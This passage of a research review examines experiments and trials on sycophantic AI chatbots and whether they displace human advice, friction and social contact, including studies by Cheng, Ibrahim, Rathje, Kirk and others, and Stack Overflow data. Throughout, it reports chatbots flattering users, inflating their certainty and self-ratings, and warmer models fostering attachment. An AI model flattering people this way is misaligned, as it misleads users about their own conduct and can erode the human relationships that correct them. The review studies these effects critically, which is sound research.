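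Cheng and colleagues suggest that the approving chatbot worked partly by keeping people's attention on themselves. In Study 3, it mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the disapproving chatbot mentioned it much more often. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers had told one chatbot to defend the user and the other to find fault, and criticizing how someone treated a friend usually requires mentioning the friend.

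### Replies labelled as human or AI

Study 2b tested whether flattery works differently when it comes from a machine. The researchers told half of the participants that the reply came from another person and half that it came from an AI system. An AI had written all the replies, and the wording was identical.

When people believed a person rather than an AI had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and its author's moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher, and were 0.67 points more willing to return to the same source. But labeling the reply as human or AI had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of flattery on either.

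Study 2b could have missed a moderate difference between human and machine flattery, because only around 200 people read each combination of reply and label. In Study 2a, which was the same size, a warm, chatty tone didn't significantly change the effect of flattery on willingness to repair, but the margin of error allowed for a change anywhere from −0.65 to 0.22 points.

Taken at face value, the result means that a flattering friend does as much harm in one conversation as a flattering chatbot. The case against assistants then depends on how often they flatter and how easy they are to reach, since their flattery doesn't seem to be unusually powerful. The result is also somewhat reassuring about displacement, because people preferred to return to a human adviser when the advice was word for word the same. But they didn't have to wait for the human or risk embarrassment, which are the obstacles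 an assistant removes.

Telling people more about the chatbot may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a follow-up that recruited 2,800 people for the same kind of eight-turn chat, always with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner labeling the chatbot as an AI, some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and others saw that warning with a description of the harms. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

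In Study 2b, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an assistant's flattery is more harmful when people believe the assistant is neutral. That could be right, but the researchers didn't randomly assign this belief, and people may call an adviser objective because its reply convinced them.

### Support from friends and from chatbots

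In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they still wanted to talk to anyone else, which none of these three experiments did. They ran five preregistered studies, four involving at most one sitting and one lasting three weeks. Two of the researchers, Cheng and Cinoo Lee, had also worked on the *Science* paper.

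In their Study 1, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice about, then rated how important different kinds of support would be. Half rated support from someone close to them and half from an AI chatbot. People wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from the person than from the chatbot (d = 0.77). They also wanted more esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), and somewhat more certainty about what to do next (d = 0.29). They valued the two sources about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

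In Study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. For the neutral version, the researchers gave the model no instructions about taking sides, then removed any validating language from its answers in a second step. Participants felt that the sycophantic version gave them more esteem support (d = 0.73), more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more certainty (d = 0.39), but no more information. So sycophancy made the chatbot better at providing what people had said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

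Of these experiments, Study 3 comes closest to testing displacement. The 592 participants named the person they would normally go to about their situation, then discussed it with one of the two chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). In the terms of research on feedback seeking, these beliefs make talking to the confidant more burdensome and less valuable.

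Both effects are small. With a d of 0.18, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time. The effort result is the less certain of the two, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time even if the chatbots had identical effects. The effects were slightly larger among people who had named a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner (0.21 and 0.29).

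Feeling that one has talked enough can also be healthy. A person who has worked out what to do about a difficult sister may not need to discuss her further. It is a problem if the person stops seeking advice because the chat made them feel understood without correcting their mistake. Study 3 didn't check whether anyone's plan was good.

Everyone in Study 3 talked to a chatbot, so the effect of the chat itself is unknown. A neutral conversation may also leave people feeling that they have talked enough. That would be displacement, and the effect of using an assistant at all would be larger than 0.26. Or a neutral conversation may give people new questions to take to a friend, and a sycophantic one may just give them fewer. In that case, people might still turn to their friends more often after a sycophantic chat than after no chat, which would be complementarity.

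### Which version people prefer

In Study 5, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people three turns with each of the three unlabelled versions of the chatbot: sycophantic, neutral and challenging. They then asked participants which one they would most want to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

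So most people picked the flattering version for its company. This is less worrying than if they had mistaken it for the best adviser, because someone who goes to an assistant for sympathy may still go elsewhere for judgement. And 45.4% of participants preferred a version that didn't take their side, so this experiment doesn't support the view, sometimes implied by critics of chatbots, that nearly everyone wants flattery.

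Cheng and colleagues also found that participants preferred the approving chatbot. They trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its morality 6 to 9% more, and in Studies 2a and 3 they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to these ratings. But the other chatbot had just told people their behaviour was unjustified, so the difference could reflect a wish to avoid that chatbot rather than dependence on the approving one.

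A small experiment suggests that criticism accounts for much of this gap in trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 4.56 for the opposing chatbot, compared with 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 5.49 for the balanced one, so agreeing with people didn't earn more trust than being balanced. Each version had only about 27 users, and some disliked the opposing one for other reasons. One participant complained that it had switched to her opinion the first time she questioned it.

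Braden Hall and William Hart published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, described here as reported in Lee (2026), a Korean article titled *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose an agreeable AI"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary one with no special instructions. Many of these comparisons don't include an ordinary chatbot. Participants who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful answers.

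The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into their answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday discussions with a baseline chatbot, two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and the baseline did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version. These results make it more reasonable to apply findings about deliberately sycophantic chatbots to the assistants people actually use.

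Hall and Hart's results also suggest that people noticed benefits from the challenging chatbot but weren't drawn to them. But Lee points out that the study recorded how much people felt they learned and how much they wrote, neither of which shows whether they made better decisions. People may write more to a chatbot that challenges them simply because they are defending themselves.

### Agreement or criticism

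Cheng's team found that an agreeable chatbot made people feel more in the right and less willing to apologise. Ibrahim's team ran an additional preregistered study with 1,099 participants to test whether discussing a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot makes people think worse of the other person. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral version, and they were no less inclined to consider the other person's perspective. A study of that size would very probably have detected effects as large as those in Cheng's Study 3.

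The two results can both be right because the comparisons differ. Let *a* be the amount by which an approving chat lowers people's willingness to make amends, compared with no chat at all, and let *c* be the amount by which a disapproving chat raises it. Cheng and colleagues compared the approving chat directly with the disapproving one, so what they measured in Study 3 was

a + c = 0.49.

Their data fit two explanations equally well. Either flattery does all the harm and criticism has no effect (an *a* of 0.49 and a *c* of zero), or flattery is harmless and criticism makes people more willing to apologise (the reverse). Ratings from before the chat, or from a group that didn't chat, would have distinguished these explanations, but participants rated themselves only after chatting. Ibrahim's comparison with a neutral chatbot comes closer to measuring *a* alone, and the difference in blame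 and perspective-taking was too small to detect.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, explaining that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval. Ibrahim's neutral chatbot may therefore also have reassured people, in which case comparing it with the sycophantic one would understate the effect of reassurance. Both groups might have ended up blaming the other person more than they would have without any chat. Ibrahim's team removed validating language from the neutral replies, but people may take a lack of criticism as approval.

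The two teams also asked different questions. Cheng's participants rated their own conduct and what they should do about it, whereas the added study asked about blame for the other person and about perspective-taking. Someone who left her brother off a guest list can feel entirely justified and still think no worse of him for being hurt. So the null result casts doubt on one explanation of Cheng's findings, that flattery turns people against each other, but it doesn't directly test the findings.

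Experiments on political opinions provide better evidence that agreement itself has an effect. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 people. Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with a validating chatbot, a disagreeable one or one without instructions, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their opinion and their certainty before and after. The second experiment repeated this with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

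Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. This suggests that *a* and *c* are both above zero, at least for political opinions. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which would make it easy to dismiss the chatbots that offered another view.

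The third experiment separated the facts in a sycophantic answer from the validation, by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for pushing people's opinions further, while the validation made the chat enjoyable. This might explain why Ibrahim's team found no rise in blame. An assistant that agrees with someone about gun control can add arguments and statistics they had never heard. But if someone complains about her sister, the assistant has only her account, so it can offer validation but few new facts. Nobody has tested this explanation, and an assistant can still supply a damaging interpretation, such as that the sister is manipulative.

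Much of the effect in Cheng's Study 3 probably came from the disapproving chatbot. People usually describe a quarrel from their own side and may already think they were mostly right, so approval is likely to change their views less than criticism does. The study would still be relevant to displacement. If criticism caused most of the effect, then eight turns of polite disapproval made people more willing to apologise, which is the kind of benefit Perry attributes to friction between people. Someone who replaces a frank friend with an agreeable assistant loses that benefit even if the assistant's agreement does no harm.

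But more apologies aren't always better. In the vignette studies the forum had at least judged the author to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the quarrels in Study 3. The researchers looked for ambiguous ones, in which reasonable arguments could support either side. Some of the participants who were told that their behaviour was "morally unacceptable" had probably done nothing wrong, and if they became more willing to apologise, the chatbot had misled them. Study 3 shows that people's judgement of themselves moves towards the chatbot's opinion, but it doesn't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

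### Which humans to compare with

A similar dispute about comparisons appeared in the letters section of *Science* in July 2026. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human answers used in Study 1. Meng argues that popular online comments and expert replies may not resemble real social life, because "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a 2026 post about the exchange on the blog Simanaitis Says). Meng adds that making assistants less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

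In a reply also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues argue that the right human comparison depends on the assistant's role. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The researchers chose human judges with no stake in the quarrel because many users think of AI as similarly neutral. They concede that people close to the advice-seeker might answer differently, and that nobody knows whether this would make the gap between humans and AI larger or smaller.

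Meng's objection matters more for displacement than this reply suggests. The assistant would be replacing a particular friend or colleague, and if that person would also have said "you did nothing wrong", the user loses little by the switch. Study 2b supports Meng because it found no sign that flattery has less effect when people think it comes from a human.

Combining Cheng's Study 1 with Study 3 gives a rough idea of how much the switch matters on average. Among the human answers to the advice requests, 12.3% explicitly approved and 19.2% explicitly disapproved. For GPT-5 the figures were 39.3% and 3.9%. Suppose an answer that takes no side leaves people halfway between the two groups in Study 3, whose willingness to repair differed by 0.49 points. Then replacing the human answers with GPT-5's lowers average willingness by

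½ × [(0.393 − 0.039) − (0.123 − 0.192)] × 0.49 ≈ 0.10 points

on the seven-point scale. The same sum for GPT-4o gives 0.06. If people instead treat every answer that takes no side as approval, as Cheng and colleagues suspect they often do, the results are about 0.08 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

The loss of a tenth of a point is very small because most advice, from people or machines, takes no clear side. But it would fall mainly on the roughly one person in six whom a human would have criticised and the assistant doesn't, and for them the full half-point is the better estimate. The calculation is crude because it combines general advice requests with quarrels, and single replies with eight-turn chats, and treats strangers on Reddit as if they were friends. If friends criticise less than those strangers do, even a tenth of a point is too high.

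### From intentions to behaviour

All of these experiments ended within minutes of the chat, so they didn't measure whether participants later apologised. People who say they should apologise often don't, and some who feel justified apologise anyway to keep the peace. Participants in Study 3 were also recalling past conflicts, many of which may have ended long before. In those cases, agreeing with "I should apologize for what happened" was more a judgement about the past than an intention to apologise.

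Expectations about friends have a similar weakness. Participants in Ibrahim's Study 3 predicted how hard it would be to make a confidant understand them, but the researchers didn't observe the conversation or find out whether it took place. Work by Epley and colleagues suggests that people are too pessimistic about reaching out. If so, a few minutes of talking with a friend could correct the prediction, unless it had already stopped the person from calling.

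Following up later would have been difficult for Cheng's team. At the end of Study 3, they told every participant whether the chatbot had been set to agree or disagree, and explained that its opinion was not a real judgement of them. This protected participants from acting on a false verdict, but anything they did the following week would have reflected the explanation as well as the chat.

In the laboratory, participants also couldn't make the choices through which displacement would happen. The researchers decided that they would consult a chatbot, which one, and when the conversation would end. At home, someone might ask an assistant first and then a friend, or show the friend the assistant's answer and hear that it left out half the story. Other people might go back to the assistant every evening and never mention the quarrel to anyone else. A small effect could fade overnight in the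 first case and build up in the second, and researchers can't tell which will happen from a single conversation.

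## Randomised trials lasting weeks

Several research teams have followed randomised groups for days or weeks, long enough for a small effect to fade or build up. In their Study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none, for three weeks. This is the closest test so far of whether an agreeable assistant changes how people regard the friends and relatives they might otherwise ask.

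### Twelve conversations with an agreeable assistant

All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers made the sycophantic and neutral assistants the same way as in their shorter studies. To make the challenging assistant, they inserted a hidden exchange into the conversation in which a user appears to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Participants didn't know which assistant they had.

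The researchers asked each person with an assistant to have four conversations a week, choosing from 16 topics. The topics involved things that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Flattery could do harm on these topics, whereas a neutral and a sycophantic assistant will say much the same about a sensible plan. The results therefore apply more to risky decisions than to ordinary questions.

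The main result was that the sycophantic version narrowed the gap between how much users wanted personal advice from the assistant and how much they wanted it from close friends and family. The gap shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19), and users became nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic version as from the people close to them.

The gap may have narrowed because people wanted their friends' advice less, which would be displacement. They may instead have wanted it as much as ever and come to like the assistant too, in which case they might ask both. The weekly questions were about the participant's own chatbot, while the question at the start was about AI chatbots in general. Comparing the answers doesn't cleanly measure how much each person's view changed, so the result is safest to read as a difference between groups. The researchers reached the same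 conclusion when they adjusted for the earlier answers.

People with the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). This is closer to what Perry fears, because the assistant seems to have made ordinary company a little less rewarding. But satisfaction was one of many exploratory measures that the researchers collected besides their four main outcomes, and when a study tests many outcomes, a few are likely to differ by chance.

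The sycophantic assistant didn't change how much time people spent with others (d = −0.03). With about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.15, so a large fall in social time is unlikely but a small one is possible. The assistant also didn't affect intellectual humility, or people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong. This was the trial's closest measure of tolerance for criticism, but people rated their own humility, and someone who sincerely claims to be open to correction may still resist it when a friend corrects them.

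### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their results to the feeling of being understood. For a friend to provide it, the friend has to listen, ask questions and imagine a situation they haven't been in, while the user has to explain it and risk a bad reaction. The sycophantic assistant gives people the same feeling with much less work. Friends may seem disappointing by comparison.

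Researchers test this kind of explanation with a mediation analysis. They check whether the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood, and whether those who felt more understood were also keener on its advice. If the difference in keenness between the groups shrinks once the analysis accounts for that feeling, the feeling may explain some of the chatbot's effect. But researchers can randomise the chatbot but not the feeling, so a person who enjoys talking to chatbots may report feeling understood and also want more advice, even if neither causes the other.

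### What the no-AI group can show

The people in Study 4 who had no assistant filled in only the first and last surveys. They could be compared with the others on intellectual humility, how understood they felt by other people and how highly they rated themselves. The weekly question about wanting the assigned chatbot's advice didn't apply to them, and the researchers tracked social time and satisfaction in surveys that this group didn't take, during the three weeks. The main findings therefore compare one kind of assistant with another.

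Studies in this area often lack a comparison without AI. A June 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that even the strongest studies of whether AI companions replace human company lacked one, and calls rigorous work on the question urgent.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that largely fills this gap. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT and randomly assigned them to give up AI for two weeks or one day. Everyone had agreed to abstain, so the groups didn't differ in their willingness to do so. Participants answered short daily questions and four longer surveys. Those who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely and interacted more with others.

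Most of these people weren't using ChatGPT for company. About a fifth said they had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers conclude that assistants may displace human connection even when people use them for practical tasks. This fits the older research on feedback, which found that employees who ask for it more often also put more effort into relationships at work. A person who asks ChatGPT how to word a difficult email misses a short conversation with a colleague.

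This result is compatible with Study 4, where time with others didn't change, because the sycophantic and neutral groups in that study both had an assistant. We would expect both results if using any assistant replaces some human contact and flattery adds little to the loss. In that case, making assistants less sycophantic would restore little of the lost contact, though it could still improve the advice.

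Giving up AI isn't quite the reverse of taking it up. People who have organised their work around an assistant may turn to colleagues during a two-week ban because they are stuck, but would find other ways to cope if it lasted longer. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and those who saw this as a detox may have made a point of seeing friends. The experiment is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of assistants displaces human contact, but it doesn't show how much of that contact provided useful friction, such as criticism.

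### A month of daily chats

The best-known trial of this kind came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The trial was half of a larger project. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the other half, which consisted of surveys of over 4,000 users and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations.

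Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The expressive voice may have led to a little more socialising than text, but the difference could be due to chance.

Newspapers usually quote the finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of time, which averaged about five minutes a day and ranged from one to 28. The analysis adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but it couldn't adjust for later events that might increase both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a friend moving away in the second week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users for about a year and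 linked companionship use to less human interaction, has the same weakness.

The text version of ChatGPT also encouraged users to spend time with other people. According to an automated classifier, an average of 23% of this version's messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested a social activity. These figures don't measure whether anyone took up the suggestions, but an assistant that often encourages human contact isn't obviously competing with it.

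Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much an AI acted like the user's friend. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that corresponded to warm, relationship-seeking behaviour. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. In the trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

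The warmer versions made people more attached. Compared with the colder versions, they increased participants' desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 and their sadness when conversations ended by 6.0. Personal conversations also made people rely on the AI more than political ones did, both by acting on its advice and by wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. This difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which suggests that bringing problems to an assistant becomes a habit.

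The habit didn't noticeably crowd out other people. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connectedness into a single measure of social health. Warm and cold versions differed on it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. This is precise enough to rule out warmth causing, within a month, a harm as large as the one Study 4 found for satisfaction. Warmth differs from flattery, though, because a warm assistant can still tell someone that they are wrong.

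People also tired of the warm versions. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ibrahim's participants picked their favourite chatbot after three turns with each, and this decline suggests that choices made so early exaggerate how much people will enjoy a chatbot later. But Kirk's participants grew more attached even as they enjoyed the chats less, so people who get bored may not go back to their friends.

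### Chatbots compared with people and with games

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) assigned 296 students in their first term at university to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen and be supportive.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It fell by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote a sentence in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The researchers suspect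 that people need to give support as well as receive it.

This kind of loss has little to do with criticism. If the grant writer stops sending her drafts to her friend, she loses his comments, but he may also stop sending her his drafts. In the trial, the human conversations did more good, and this didn't depend on anyone being a good critic.

The comparison favoured the humans in some ways. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the student pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. A third of the students who texted each other exchanged contact details at the end, which may not be possible outside a campus full of newcomers. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers warn that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier, and that more isolated people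 might benefit from one. The trial shows what people would lose by swapping a person for a chatbot, but it can't show how often they make that swap, because the researchers assigned the partners.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games, which involved neither AI nor company. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. But with so few participants, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in Study 4.

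In Guingrich and Graziano's mediation analysis, participants who wanted more company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers call this a possible cause for concern. But their score measured only the size of the effect, so a participant who said Replika had greatly helped her friendships scored the same as one who said it had greatly harmed them.

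*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial of Flourish, an app designed to bring people together. The app prompts students to take actions such as expressing gratitude to someone. Compared with a control group, students who had the app became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging. The effects were tiny, but they fit the view that AI can complement human contact, and the researchers suspect that the prompts to act in the real world were part of the reason.

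### Comfort with asking people

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) directly examined people's willingness to consult others. The trial, run at Google DeepMind, lasted only five days but had 992 participants, who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from an AI. One version had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and another had a profile based on a long questionnaire. Before and after, participants rated how comfortable they were asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice.

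Akbulut and colleagues report that over five days people became less comfortable asking all three kinds of human adviser, except in the group whose AI had a profile. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of the humans. However, the published figures don't establish a fall, because they compare final comfort with humans to final comfort with the chatbot and only partly adjust for where people started. Suppose people rate their comfort with the chatbot at 5 and with friends at 4, both before and after the trial. The adjustment removes only 0.55 of that one-point difference, so friends would still appear 0.45 points behind even though nobody's ratings had changed.

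The comparison between randomised groups is more reliable. People whose AI had a profile of them ended up more comfortable asking experts than people whose AI knew nothing about them (d = 0.29), and perhaps more comfortable asking friends (d = 0.25, though this could be chance). The researchers suggest that an AI that uses a file of personal data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. They didn't test that explanation. There was also no group without an AI, so it is unclear whether the profile made people more comfortable or the other versions made them less so.

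### What the trials measured

| Trial | People and length | What it compared | Result for human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 4 | 1,364 for 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI; no AI | Slightly less satisfaction with sycophantic AI, no change in time with others |
| *AI Deactivation* | 625 for 2 weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | More interaction and less loneliness without AI |
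| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | Text and two voices, three kinds of topic | Slightly less socialising overall, with no AI-free group |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks | Five degrees of warmth | No effect on social health |
| Li | 296 for 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student, journal | Less loneliness only with the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for 3 weeks | Replika, word games | No overall effect |
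| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 for 5 days | AI with a profile, with memory, with neither | More comfort asking experts with a profile |

Trials that compare versions of a chatbot mostly find that, within a month, a more flattering or warmer version changes how people feel about the AI but has little or no measurable effect on how much they see other people. The main exception is the lower satisfaction in Study 4. The one experiment that took away people's own assistants found a change in behaviour.

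No trial reports how often participants asked another person to criticise their work or plans, or how they reacted when someone did. The questions about advice are the closest measure, but people often ask for advice when they want sympathy. Loneliness is a less direct measure, because a person can have plenty of company and no one who tells them the truth. A trial could test both parts of displacement at fairly low cost by offering each participant, at the end, a stranger's critical comments on a plan they had discussed with the AI, then recording who read the comments and who changed the plan.

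Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and questioned them again two to three weeks later. About 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did about 60% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies, which suggests that some people readily say yes to this question. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than those who had discussed hobbies. The study measured mood and well-being, so it can't show whether participants checked the advice with anyone before acting on it.

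### From paid participants to everyday users

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use assistants. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose satisfaction with one's social life follows a bell curve, and flattery lowers everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations. The share of people below the level that used to mark the least satisfied tenth would then rise from 10% to 14%, or by four million people among 100 million users.

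But few users get the dose that Study 4 gave. Its participants had 12 conversations about personal decisions in three weeks, all with an assistant set up to flatter. In the deactivation experiment, about 3% of conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. At that rate, a user would need around 18 conversations a day to have 12 personal ones in three weeks. Anthropic's grader also found sycophancy in only a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships. The four million figure is therefore much too high for typical users, though some people ask for personal advice every day and may get a larger dose than the trial gave.

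Trials that assign people paid chat sessions may also miss displacement, even if it is common. Ibrahim's participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing all the sessions. They talked to the assistant because a session was due, and probably not because something had just gone wrong and they were deciding whom to call. A paid session adds a conversation to someone's day but may not replace one with a person. This could be another reason why only the deactivation experiment found a change in contact.

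The trials also used older or smaller models than the leading ones. Study 4 ran in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used a much smaller model. This matters more for what people gain from an assistant than for flattery, which the researchers deliberately produced and could produce again with a newer model. If a current assistant gives better advice than GPT-4o did, users have a better reason to prefer it to their friends, and a narrower gap between assistant and friends would partly reflect good judgement.

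Newer assistants may also be better at making people feel attached. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by about one point per year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical 2025 model was more than halfway from Llama's ordinary manner to that peak.

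## Records of programmers' questions, collaboration and code review

Programmers do much of their work on public websites that keep every question, reply and objection with its date. Researchers can compare what programmers did there before and after AI assistants arrived, without relying on what anyone says they would do. This gives better evidence than paid chat sessions, which can't show whom people would otherwise have asked. However, the public records omit private messages and in-person conversations.

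### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Since 2008, programmers have posted questions on the website Stack Overflow for strangers to answer. Readers vote posts up or down, and experienced members close questions they consider duplicates or badly explained. Newcomers often find this unpleasant. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met with obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative votes.

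Anyone can check the number of questions by querying the site's database through a public page. Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026. PPC Land's yearly totals from the same query show when the fall happened.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
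| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Press figures conflict, partly because some are out of date. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* reports that monthly questions have fallen nearly 76% since ChatGPT's launch. That was about right in the second half of 2024, but by July 2026 the monthly count was almost 99% below its 2022 average. The query leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the real fall is probably a little steeper. The query also counts only new questions, and many people may still read the old answers.

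The decline began well before ChatGPT. The number of questions asked each year fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, with most of the drop after 2020. If it had kept falling at the 2020–2022 rate of about 15% a year, the site would have received roughly 817,000 questions in 2025, but it received about an eighth of that. The earlier trend therefore accounts for only a small part of the later decline, unless something other than AI accelerated it.

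*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's own effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four similar forums that the researchers expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were for university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. The others were Stack Overflow's Russian version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The researchers subtracted the change in weekly posts on these forums after ChatGPT's launch from the change on Stack Overflow. This would cancel out the effects of holidays and anything else that affected all five sites equally.

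By the end of April 2023, posting on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from the comparison forums. The shortfall averaged 15% over the first six months. Both figures count answers as well as questions. Questions alone fell by about 10%, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak. The 10% figure is more relevant to feedback seeking, because people who post answers aren't asking for anything.

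The same method can't measure the much larger fall since then. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, people in Russia and China soon had good models of their own, and models got better at mathematics, so the comparison forums stopped being a useful baseline.

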